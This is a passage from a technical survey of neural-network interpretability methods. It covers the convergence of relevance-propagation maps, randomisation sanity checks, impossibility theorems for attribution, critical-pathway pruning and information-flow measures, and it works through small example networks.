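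The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit as the number of layers grows. In that limit, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. Two orthogonal columns would mean that two neurons draw on entirely separate units. Fully connected layers satisfy the second condition. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so they converge more slowly across the image. Real networks have finitely many layers, so how far their maps converge has to be measured.

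To measure it, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the last layer with two random vectors, passed each back through the network, and compared the resulting directions at each layer. They did this for 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For most of the rules they tested, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. With the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

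They also kept the trained weights unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. For the converging rules, the maps for the two classes had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. This matches Gibaru and Nyiri's later finding that the positive-only rule ranks pixels almost identically for the top two classes.

### Which rules escape

Negative shares can prevent convergence. Suppose the matrix in every layer is

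B = [ 2  −1 ; −1  2 ]

The columns still add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. After one layer the maps of p and q are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), after two they are (5, −4) and (−4, 5), and after three they are (14, −13) and (−13, 14). The maps move apart instead of together. The scores grow while their total stays at 1, so the basic rule can produce large values that mostly cancel.

The basic rule's maps did not converge in the experiments, because in ReLU networks the rule equals gradient times input, and gradients do not converge in this way. DeepLIFT's maps did not converge either. The version in the study tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and a negative weight turns one into the other. When the researchers removed this conversion, the maps converged, as the theory predicts. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and methods that only rerun the network are also unaffected,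 because they do not change the rules of the backward pass.

Including some negative shares does not always prevent convergence, as the αβ rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and such large values give noisy maps. Clean maps from these rules therefore hardly depend on the target, and users have to accept noise to get maps that do.

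Combining rules helps only partly. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule below them made VGG-16's maps respond to randomisation, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker, while the details within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence across the image.

Others subtract a map for the competing classes from the map for the chosen class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that ordinary relevance maps on a VGG network still showed a bird after several of the network's blocks were randomised, while a version in which classes compete removed much of the bird's outline. Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction makes maps more sensitive to the class, but point out that the two maps have still converged.

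The theorem does not explain guided backpropagation, because that method still multiplies by negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for both guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, with milder assumptions.

### Two hidden neurons with the same explanation

Most of these experiments explain class scores, but the argument applies equally to hidden neurons. If p and q are hidden neurons four layers above the input, the positive-only rule gives them nearly the same input map, although each depends mainly on a different unit below it. In the simpler five-unit network, the same rule gives x1 and x2 relevances of 1 and 2 whether the target is t or h1, although h2 inhibits only t.

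This problem is more serious for some neurons than others. A neuron close to the input has few matrices below it, so its map is unlikely to have converged much. In a convolutional network, neurons at distant positions respond to different parts of the image and keep different maps. The risk is greatest for different channels at the same position in a deep layer, which are the neurons someone would want to tell apart. Comparing their relevance in the layer directly below is more informative than comparing pixel maps, as the first row of the table shows.

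### Objections to the test

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the first version of Adebayo and colleagues' study, drew a reply within months. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly applied the cascading randomisation test to integrated gradients on handwritten digits. They argued for keeping the signs of the scores, and integrated gradients pass the test when the signs are kept. The objection is convincing for this method, because a score's meaning reverses when it changes from positive to negative, and absolute values hide that change.

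Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped invent relevance propagation, made a broader criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They observed that the randomisation test disagrees with occlusion tests, such as the patch-blurring test that Gibaru and Nyiri later used. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 photographs, blurring the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image one after another. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three under randomisation.

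They give two reasons for the disagreement, and the simpler one is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned random pixels would therefore do as well as possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the network's learned weights.

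The other reason is that randomising the top of a network preserves much of its behaviour. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Skip connections also preserve behaviour, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

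Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. With random weights centred on zero, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing the stronger group's positive contribution to a neuron. Maps made before and after randomisation will therefore often highlight the same regions.

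Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. They suggest measuring change only at inputs to which the lower layers respond, and leaving out what passes through skip connections. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the results vary with how the weights are randomised.

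These are good reasons not to treat low similarity as a good score, but they do not answer the case against the positive-only rule. The comparison between the correct class and a random class uses the trained network throughout, so randomisation cannot explain why the two maps are nearly identical. Some overlap is reasonable because both classes depend on the same lower layers, but that does not explain an SSIM close to 1 when other methods score 0.4 to 0.8. The occlusion results are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a map can score well on such tests simply by covering the main object.

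### Comparing trajectories instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* derives the αβ rule from a two-player game and also examines what happens to information about the later layers. It treats the backward pass as a distribution over trajectories, the routes the game can take from the output towards the input. The relevance map shows only where these trajectories end, so it leaves out their paths through the later layers.

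The positive-only rule gives the simplest example, because its shares can serve as probabilities. From neuron p above, a trajectory moves to the first unit with probability 0.7 and to the second with probability 0.3. If an output passes 90 percent of its relevance to p and 10 percent to q, and randomising the output layer reverses these shares, the map four layers further down changes only from (0.574, 0.426) to (0.568, 0.432). However, most trajectories now pass through q instead of p.

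To measure the change, the study uses the Hellinger distance between two distributions Π_A and Π_B:

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A(ζ)·Π_B(ζ)))

The sum covers every trajectory ζ. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectories in common. In the example, the lower layers are the same in both cases, so the sum reduces to √(0.9·0.1) + √(0.1·0.9) = 0.6, and H = √0.4, or about 0.63. Computing the sum one layer at a time gives the exact distance in a single backward pass, without listing the trajectories.

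In real image classifiers, H rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and quickly levelled off near the distance between two completely random networks. That distance is slightly below 1 because trajectories can end early at inactive neurons, and even unrelated networks share some of these short trajectories. For trajectories that reached the input, the distance was about 1.

The maps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the αβ rule's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of the methods tested. Across images, H was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the maps, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

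This shows that the backward calculation does depend on the later weights, but that reducing the trajectories to a map removes this dependence. The result is encouraging for finding pathways, because the intermediate units and connections may still carry information that is missing from the pixels. It doesn't improve the maps themselves, which still fail according to the study.

A large H is also easy to get, because changing the shares in any layer changes the trajectories, so almost any altered network will look different. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output and every input map the same but changes the trajectories that pass through those units. H can therefore be large for two networks that compute the same function. The study reports that, on every architecture, at least one of its two games separates same-class image pairs from different-class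 pairs. It does not test whether the most probable trajectories are the ones that matter when someone intervenes on the network, and it notes that benchmarks are still needed to assess how useful H is.

### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the convergence problem but have other limits. People may use an input's score to infer how the response would change if that input changed by up to some amount δ. For example, they may take a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the response, and a score of zero as a sign that the input makes no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for rich enough classes of models, such inferences may be no better than guessing.

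The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. If there are several baselines, completeness is measured against the average response to them. Linearity means that if the response is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline at least sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It further assumes that the class of models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

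The proof works because completeness makes the score depend on the function's values at baselines far from x. If a function f depends on only one input, completeness requires that input's score to be f(x) minus the average of f over the baselines. Whatever f does near x, it can be changed near the baselines to give the score any value.

For example, in the five-unit network with x1 held at 1, t rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 3 as x2 goes from 0 to 2. With a baseline of 0, x2 gets a score of 3 − 2 = 1. Another network might compute u = 2 + x2/2, which also goes from 2 to 3 and gives x2 a score of 1. At x2 = 2, a small increase in x2 lowers t but raises u, and nobody can tell from the score alone which network produced it.

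For a test that uses only the score, sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling the behaviour out in any model that has the alternative. By the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin already achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

The theorem's scope is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. It concerns behaviour near the input and does not contradict the score of 1, which correctly describes the difference between x2 = 2 and x2 = 0. It is a worst-case result, so someone who knows that a model is nearly linear can do better. It does not cover the positive-only rule, which is not linear in this sense, because a negative term reduces the scores of the positive ones instead of receiving a score itself. The theorem does apply to hidden neurons, because the argument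 does not require f to be a network's final output.

To see whether trained networks behave like the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, then tested whether the scores predicted if raising the input would increase the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and estimated Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method, including these two, was close to guessing. The failure is therefore not confined to artificial examples. The image tests looked at single pixels, and larger regions might give different results.

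*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the response is sensitive to an input. For a larger change, one can run the model at many values of the input and see whether the response ever moves by more than a threshold ε. If the response never changes faster than L per unit of input, then n random values within a range of δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability at least

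1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(L·δ) is 0.1, for instance, 22 runs give a probability of about 90 percent. This is practical for one input or one upstream unit, but the number of runs grows exponentially when several have to vary together. The researchers estimate that a comparable test for ten pixels would take about 20,000 runs.

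## Critical pathways, 2018 to 2021: pruning against contribution

From 2018, researchers searched directly for a small subnetwork that gives the same response as the whole network on one input. Scores for individual units do not show which group of units is enough to produce a response. For example, removing a few filters with high conductance usually changed an image classifier's prediction, but those filters might not have produced the prediction on their own.

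### The pruning objective

Pruning removes weights or units from a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster on a whole dataset. To explain one response, one prunes for a single input instead. Let a be the activations of all the hidden units on input x, and let m be a mask with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to remove. Khakzar and colleagues write the pruning objective as

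minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)) over m, subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Here Φ(x) is the original response, ⊙ multiplies each activation by its mask value, L measures the difference between the two responses, and ‖m‖₀ is the number of units kept. The smallest κ that still preserves the response gives the sparsest pathway.

The objective compares only the final responses. Removing a unit changes the inputs to later layers, so the remaining units can take values they did not have in the original run.

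There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to keep 100 units out of 1,000, so methods cannot check every mask and have to approximate.

### Distillation-guided routing

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the mask with adjustable gates. Each channel's output is multiplied by its own gate λ, which can be any number from 0 to 10. The gates for one image minimise

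L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ·Σ|λ|

where Λ stands for all the gates. The first term is the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ·log qᵢ between the full network's class probabilities p and the gated network's probabilities q. Training one model to match another's probabilities is known as distillation, which gives the method its name. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes gates towards zero unless the prediction depends on them. The researchers set γ to 0.05. The method works as follows:

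1. Set every gate to 1, which reproduces the full network.
2. Adjust the gates by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
3. After each adjustment, set any negative gate to 0, because a negative gate would reverse the channel's effect.
4. After 30 adjustments, choose the gates with the lowest value of the objective among those that left the top class unchanged. If there are none, set all the gates back to 1.

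In the five-unit network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, keeping only h1 gives t = 6 and keeping only h2 gives t = 0, so neither hidden unit alone reproduces the response of 3. But a gate of 0.5 on h1 and 0 on h2 gives t = 2 · 1.5 = 3, with the smallest penalty of any pair of gates that gives exactly 3. The gated network produces the right response by weakening h1 instead of through inhibition by h2.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet using VGG-16, and added two other classifiers in the supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

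| Network | Channels kept by gates | Channels kept when pruning by activation | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, gated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 88.1% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 72.3% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

The top class never changes because the method keeps only gates that preserve it. The comparison with activation pruning is uneven, since activation pruning could only remove channels, while gates can also strengthen or weaken the ones that remain.

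The researchers then removed the selected channels from the full VGG-16 network. Removing the 1 percent with the largest gates (0.13 percent of all channels) lowered top-1 accuracy by 34 percent, and removing all the selected channels brought it close to zero. This is better evidence than the preserved prediction, because removing a channel that was inactive in the original run would have no effect. It shows that the network needs at least some of the selected channels, although the researchers did not compare them with randomly chosen ones.

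The gates also reflected the content of the images. Images of the same class had increasingly similar gates in deeper layers. Within the tench class, a freshwater fish, clustering the gates separated side views of the fish from images of it held by anglers. Human raters found these clusters more consistent than clusters of the network's late activations in 52 percent of comparisons, and less consistent in 22 percent.

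Wang and colleagues also examined adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a particular misclassification. The gates for such an image resembled those for the original image in early layers and those for the attacker's chosen class in later layers. A classifier given only the gates distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with a score of up to 0.92 on VGG-16 and up to 0.78 on AlexNet, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

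These results show that the gates carry information about the image and the prediction. This is partly expected, since the method fits the gates to the prediction. The results do not establish that the gated network works the same way as the original.

### Units that were silent in the original run

Khakzar and colleagues argue that a pathway can satisfy the pruning objective without having produced the original response. If an active unit was inhibiting another unit, removing the first can switch on the second. The pruned network may then rely on a unit whose activation was zero when the full network processed the input.

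A small extension of the five-unit network shows this. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 6, h1 is 7, h2 is 5, and h2 keeps t inactive. Suppose h1 also feeds a new unit, u = ReLU(2·h1), and the output is y = u + t.

| Units kept | h1 | h2 | u | t | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| h1 and u | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| h1 and t | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Both pathways keep two units and give exactly the right output, so they score the same on the pruning objective. But t contributed nothing in the original run. It produces the response in the last row only because h2, which had silenced it, has been removed.

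To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for such pathways:

1. Score each unit by |a·∂Φ/∂a|, the absolute value of gradient times activation.
2. Remove the unit with the lowest score above zero.
3. Run the network again, recalculate the scores, and repeat until κ units remain.

This greedy algorithm leaves silent units in place, whereas an ordinary one would remove them first because they score zero. These units can become active as the algorithm removes others.

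The researchers ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10 percent of the units. About 69 percent of the units it kept had been inactive in the original run. For distillation-guided routing with all gates starting at 1, the figure was about 8 percent. Starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 produced pathways further from the originally active units.

The 69 percent comes from an algorithm designed to find silent units, so it shows what the objective permits, not what pruning usually does. The researchers also give no figures for how closely the remaining units reproduced the response. The routing results are more informative about normal use. Because the gates start at 1, the search begins at the original network and stays near it, which may explain why Wang and colleagues found meaningful pathways. However, this protection comes from the starting point, not from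 the objective.

A pathway that reproduces the response therefore shows that the network can produce it that way, but not that it did so in the original run. Checking this also requires comparing the pathway's internal activations with those in the original run. In the last row of the table, this comparison shows that t has risen from 0 to 14. The same problem affects later work on finding circuits in language models.

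### Selecting units by contribution

The alternative that Khakzar and colleagues propose is to score the units in the original network and keep those with the highest scores. The scores come from the original run, so removing one unit cannot change another unit's score. They use two measures:

- NeuronMCT uses the same score as the greedy algorithm, but calculates it only once.
- NeuronIntGrad applies integrated gradients to the units of each layer, with a baseline of zero. The researchers use 50 steps and treat the result as an approximation of the Shapley value.

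Silent units score zero on both measures because each formula multiplies by the unit's activation. Khakzar and colleagues also prove that a silent unit has an exact Shapley value of zero, because setting its activation to zero changes nothing, whichever other units in the layer are present.

The proof depends on the zero baseline. If an inhibitory unit is active on most inputs but silent on the current one, the response is higher than it would be with the unit at its average value. With the average as the baseline, the silent unit would therefore receive a positive score.

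In the extended example, gradient times activation gives h1 and u scores of 14 each and t and h2 scores of 0, so keeping the top two units selects the pathway that the network used. But the score for h2 is misleading, because removing h2 would switch on t and double the output to 28. Integrated gradients also give h2 a score of 0, because t stays silent at every step between the baseline and the actual activations. The exact Shapley value of h2 is −7. Both approximations can therefore exclude an active unit whose role is to keep another unit silent.

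The researchers rank all the units in the network together instead of taking a fixed share from each layer. They justify this for NeuronIntGrad by completeness, but completeness fixes only each layer's total. When layers have similar totals, units in narrow layers tend to score higher because fewer units share the total. The ranking also doesn't check that the selected units form a connected path. On VGG-16, the pathways selected by the two measures were similar in the later layers and differed more in the earlier ones.

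### The gradient of a pathway

To find which parts of the input a selected pathway of hidden units responds to, Khakzar and colleagues hold every unit outside the pathway constant at its original activation, then take the gradient of the response with respect to the input. They call this the pathway gradient. The constants pass no gradient back, so the result is the sum over paths that go only through selected units.

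In the five-unit network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, suppose the pathway contains only h1. With h2 held at 1, the target is t = ReLU(2·h1 − 3), and the pathway gradient is (2, 2), whereas the full gradient is (2, −1). The pathway gradient omits the inhibition through h2, so it describes the effect of x2 through h1 but not x2's total effect on the response.

The researchers prove that the network with these constants is locally linear, meaning that its gradient stays the same throughout some region around the input. The argument has three steps:

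1. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. For a unit with weighted sum z, the distance from the input to the point where it would switch is |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input.
2. Units outside the pathway are constants and cannot switch.
3. Every unit in the pathway has a nonzero score, so it is active and z is greater than zero. The distance to the nearest switch is therefore also greater than zero.

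In the example's full network, the hidden unit h2 switches first, at a distance of 1. Holding h2 constant leaves only h1 to switch, at a distance of 3/√2, or about 2.1.

This guarantee is limited. An ordinary ReLU network is also linear in some region around almost every input, because the only exceptions are inputs at which some unit's weighted sum is exactly zero. The proof gives no minimum size for the region, so it does not show that pathway gradients are stable under input changes of practical size.

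Holding the other units constant also preserves the network's original response at x for any selection of units, even a random one. The preserved response is therefore not evidence that the pathway could produce it alone.

### Testing the pathway and testing the map

Khakzar and colleagues examined what the pathways encode by generating images that maximised the response of a network restricted to one pathway. For a photograph of figs, keeping all the originally active units produced an image resembling the photograph. With only 2 percent of the units, the pathways selected by contribution produced mainly the figs. Most of the pathways selected by pruning produced something like noise, although routing with gates starting at 1 did better.

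They also looked at the top unit each method selected in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. The two contribution measures selected a unit that responds to the bird's eye, and routing with gates starting at 1 selected one related to feathers. The other pruning methods selected units with no clear connection to the image.

These examples support the claim that selecting units by contribution finds ones related to the image. But the list of active units already contains much information about the image, as the first reconstruction shows. A recognisable reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the selected units caused the response.

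The larger tests evaluated the input maps. In the input degradation test, the researchers removed pixels from least to most important and measured how much the output changed. In the retraining test, they removed the most important pixels from the images, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Retraining prevents the accuracy from falling merely because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. A better map gives a smaller change in output in the first test and a lower accuracy in the second.

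| Map | Degradation, ImageNet | Degradation, bird photographs | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Gradient × input | 0.043 | 0.090 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
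| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Pathway gradients clearly do better than methods that score pixels directly. The researchers suggest this is because a hidden unit responds to a group of related pixels, whereas removing one pixel from an object has little effect. When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the maps also changed, so the maps passed the test that several relevance rules fail.

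The results are good evidence for the maps but only indirect evidence for the pathways. Khakzar and colleagues take the quality of the maps as confirmation that the pathways correspond to important input features, but the degradation test removed pixels from the input to the original network, not to the selected pathway, and the retraining test used new networks. Grad-CAM, which does not select a pathway, scored about as well. The researchers also did not compare their maps with pathway gradients from randomly chosen active units.

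### Preserving a hidden unit across many images

A more direct test keeps only the selected parts of the network and checks whether the target still responds as before. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) apply this test to hidden channels in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They prune kernels, the small filters that connect one channel to another, while minimising the total change in the target's activation over many images. They do not retrain the network, so the remaining kernels keep their original weights.

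They choose which kernels to keep by ranking them by contribution. Their preferred score is the absolute value of gradient times activation, computed on each kernel's output and averaged over image positions. Another score, FORCE, is recalculated repeatedly during pruning, because a kernel's importance in the full network may differ from its importance in the pruned one. Recalculating made little difference in tests on several image classifiers. Choosing kernels by either score preserved the targets better than keeping those with the largest weights.

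In a version of AlexNet trained to have many small weights, keeping half of the relevant kernels preserved all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers, with activations on 2,000 images that had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. With fewer kernels, the results varied widely between channels, but some were preserved with only 0.1 percent of the relevant kernels. For one channel in AlexNet's third layer, keeping 13 of 12,864 kernels gave activations highly correlated with the originals.

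An accidental match is much less likely on 2,000 activations than on one, and a unit is unlikely to be silent on all the images, so the silent-unit problem is less serious. However, Hamblin and colleagues selected and tested the kernels on the same number of random images, and they did not check whether the units between the input and the target kept their original values. Their measure is the absolute value of a correlation, so it also ignores the scale and sign of the response.

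A pathway that works for many images can combine several mechanisms. Hamblin and colleagues divided the pathway of a channel that responds to both terriers and metal into smaller ones by scoring kernels on separate groups of images. The smaller pathways come closer to explaining what drove the channel on a particular image.

### Using relevance paths to locate faults

Some researchers select pathways to find out why a network makes mistakes. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, start with the selection rule from *NPC*. In each layer, it takes the smallest set of units whose relevances add up to more than a fraction α of the class score:

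Σ Rᵢ > α·f(x)

*NPC* sets α to 0.7. In the five-unit network, the threshold is therefore 0.7 · 3 = 2.1. The hidden units h1 and h2 have relevances of 6 and −3, so the rule selects only h1. The rule can always reach the threshold without units of negative relevance, so it leaves out inhibition. In tests reported in *NPC*, setting the selected units to zero changed the prediction for 98.9 percent of inputs on average, which is evidence that the network depends on them.

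Hashemifar and colleagues then search the selected units for those that are active more often when the network makes a mistake. One of their measures, Tarantula, comes from software debugging. If a unit is active in a share F of the failures and a share P of the successes, its suspiciousness is F/(F + P). For example, a unit active in 80 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes scores 0.8. The most suspicious units in each layer form a suspicious path.

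The researchers tested each path by altering images that the network classifies correctly so that they activate the suspicious units, one layer after another. They used six small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75 percent, compared with 89.90 percent for DeepFault, an earlier method that ranks units without selecting paths. Activating all the layers at once gave 60.61 percent.

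These rates appear to be the share of misclassified images that activated the suspicious units. They do not measure how many faults a method finds. DeepFault's rate was 100 percent on one network that still classified more than 99 percent of the altered images correctly. For the new method, an average of 96.9 percent of all the altered images activated the suspicious units, so activation did not distinguish misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

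The effect on accuracy is more informative. On the same network, with 50 suspicious units per layer, the new method reduced accuracy on the altered images to 15 percent under one measure of suspiciousness, while DeepFault left it above 99 percent. But the two methods used different settings for altering the images, and on handwritten digits the new method made changes up to about twice as large. The experiments did not include a comparison with equally large changes aimed at randomly chosen paths.

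The experiments therefore show that activating these units can cause misclassification, but not that the units caused the network's original mistakes. To test whether they did, one could plant a known fault and see whether the method finds it, or correct the suspected units and see whether the mistakes disappear.

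## Information-theoretic measures of flow, from 2019

Relevance methods and critical pathways explain one response to one input. From 2019, researchers also began to measure which units and connections carry information about a chosen variable, such as the correct label or a person's sex. This question concerns many inputs at once, because a unit carries information about a variable only if the two vary together. (In research on language models, "information flow" often refers to attribution scores on connections instead.)

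The basic measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

The sum covers every pair of values, and the result is in bits. Independent variables have a mutual information of 0. A fair coin and a perfect copy of it have a mutual information of 1 bit.

Applying this to the five-unit network requires a set of inputs. Suppose x1 is 0 or 1 and x2 is 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The last column shows the target if the weight from h2 were −4 instead of −3.

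| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | t | t with a weight of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the original network, t has a different value for each input, so it carries 1 bit about x1 and 1 bit about x2. The same is true of h1, while h2 carries 1 bit about x2 and none about x1. These amounts have no sign, so they do not show that h2 inhibits the target. They also depend on the set of inputs. If x2 were always 2, it would carry no information, however strongly it affected t.

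### Neural Information Flow

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Neural Information Flow (NIF), which gives each connection between neighbouring layers a value based on mutual information. Activations are continuous and their distribution is unknown, so they estimated the information from samples. One of their three estimators counts how many samples lie close together in each variable, and another trains a second neural network. To allow for redundancy, they also subtracted 0.0005 times the information that an input shares with other inputs.

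To score input i for output j, the method multiplies the values along each path and adds up the products:

Aᵢⱼ = Σ_paths Π_links NIF(link)

Mutual information does not combine in this way, although the formula resembles the chain rule. In the five-unit network, the exact mutual information is 2 bits between h1 and t, 1 bit between h2 and t, and 1 bit on each connection from an input to a hidden unit. The formula gives x1 a score of 1·2 = 2 and x2 a score of 1·2 + 1·1 = 3, although x2 contains only 1 bit in total. With a weight of −4, both inputs would score 1, although t would no longer depend on x2. The mutual information between h1 and t does not show which part of h1's information reaches t.

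Davis and colleagues visualised the method on very small networks trained to classify iris flowers and banknotes. Setting weights with low NIF to zero reduced accuracy only slightly at first. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare attributions for a handwritten-digit network with the raw mutual information between inputs and outputs. The test's statistic ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for samples that do not overlap.

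NIF had a statistic of 1.0 with a p-value of 0.011, and integrated gradients had 0.25 with a p-value of 0.996. This means that NIF differed from the raw mutual information as much as possible, and integrated gradients matched it most closely. Davis and colleagues instead read the results as showing that NIF matched it best.

### What pairwise information misses

Even perfect estimates for single connections can miss information that several connections carry together. Let M and Z be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. One connection carries Z, and another carries M XOR Z, which is 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match. A ReLU network can compute M XOR Z as ReLU(M − Z) + ReLU(Z − M).

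Knowing the value of either connection alone leaves M equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each connection has zero mutual information with M. XOR-ing the two signals recovers M, so together they carry 1 bit about it. A map of pairwise information would show M disappearing in one layer and reappearing in the next.

Conditional mutual information, I(M;A|B), detects this. It is the information that A gives about M when B is already known. In the example, I(M; M XOR Z | Z) = 1 bit.

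In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) looked for a definition of information flow under which information about a message M cannot vanish from every connection and later return. Three simple definitions do not meet this requirement.

| A connection carries information about M if its signal depends on M … | Signals for which this fails |
|---|---|
| on its own | Z and M XOR Z |
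| on its own or given one other signal | Z₁, Z₂ and M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂ |
| on its own or given all the other signals | two copies of Z and two copies of M XOR Z |

The third definition fails because each signal has a copy among the others, so it adds nothing once they are known. The definition they adopt, M-information flow, allows any selection of the other signals. A connection E carries flow about M if there is some set S of other connections at the same stage, possibly empty, such that

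I(M; X_E | X_S) > 0

where X_E is the signal on E and X_S are the signals on S.

This definition comes with a guarantee. If a unit's output depends on M, then at least one path leads to it from the source of M with flow about M on every connection. The proof assumes that there is no such path:

1. One can then draw a line through the network between the source and the unit so that no connection crossing the line carries flow about M.
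2. The first units beyond the line receive signals only from across it. By the definition, these signals are independent of M even in combination, so the outputs of these units are too.
3. Later units combine those outputs with further signals from across the line. Since the definition covers every set of other signals, the combination still contains nothing about M.
4. Repeating step 3 reaches the unit in question, whose output must be independent of M. This contradicts the starting point.

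Oddly, the definition also counts the connection carrying Z as carrying flow about M, even though Z isn't computed from M. Z and M XOR Z are statistically interchangeable, because each is a fair coin flip independent of M and the two together determine M. No measure based only on observing these signals can distinguish them. An intervention can, because changing M changes M XOR Z but not Z.

Flow can therefore begin at a unit that received none, end at a unit, or continue in several copies, so unlike relevance, it is not conserved. The definition determines only whether a connection carries flow, not what share of a response came through it.

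### Testing flow against pruning

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested whether the amount of information flow on a connection predicts the effect of removing it. They measured information flow about the correct label and about a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not influence the prediction.

They first turned the definition into a quantity. A neuron's flow is the largest conditional mutual information it has with M, when conditioning on any set of other neurons in its layer. Because a neuron sends the same activation along every outgoing connection, they multiplied its flow by the absolute value of each connection's weight.

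For most of the tests, they estimated the information by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the activations. If the attribute has two equally common values and the classifier is right in a share a of cases, the activations contain at least

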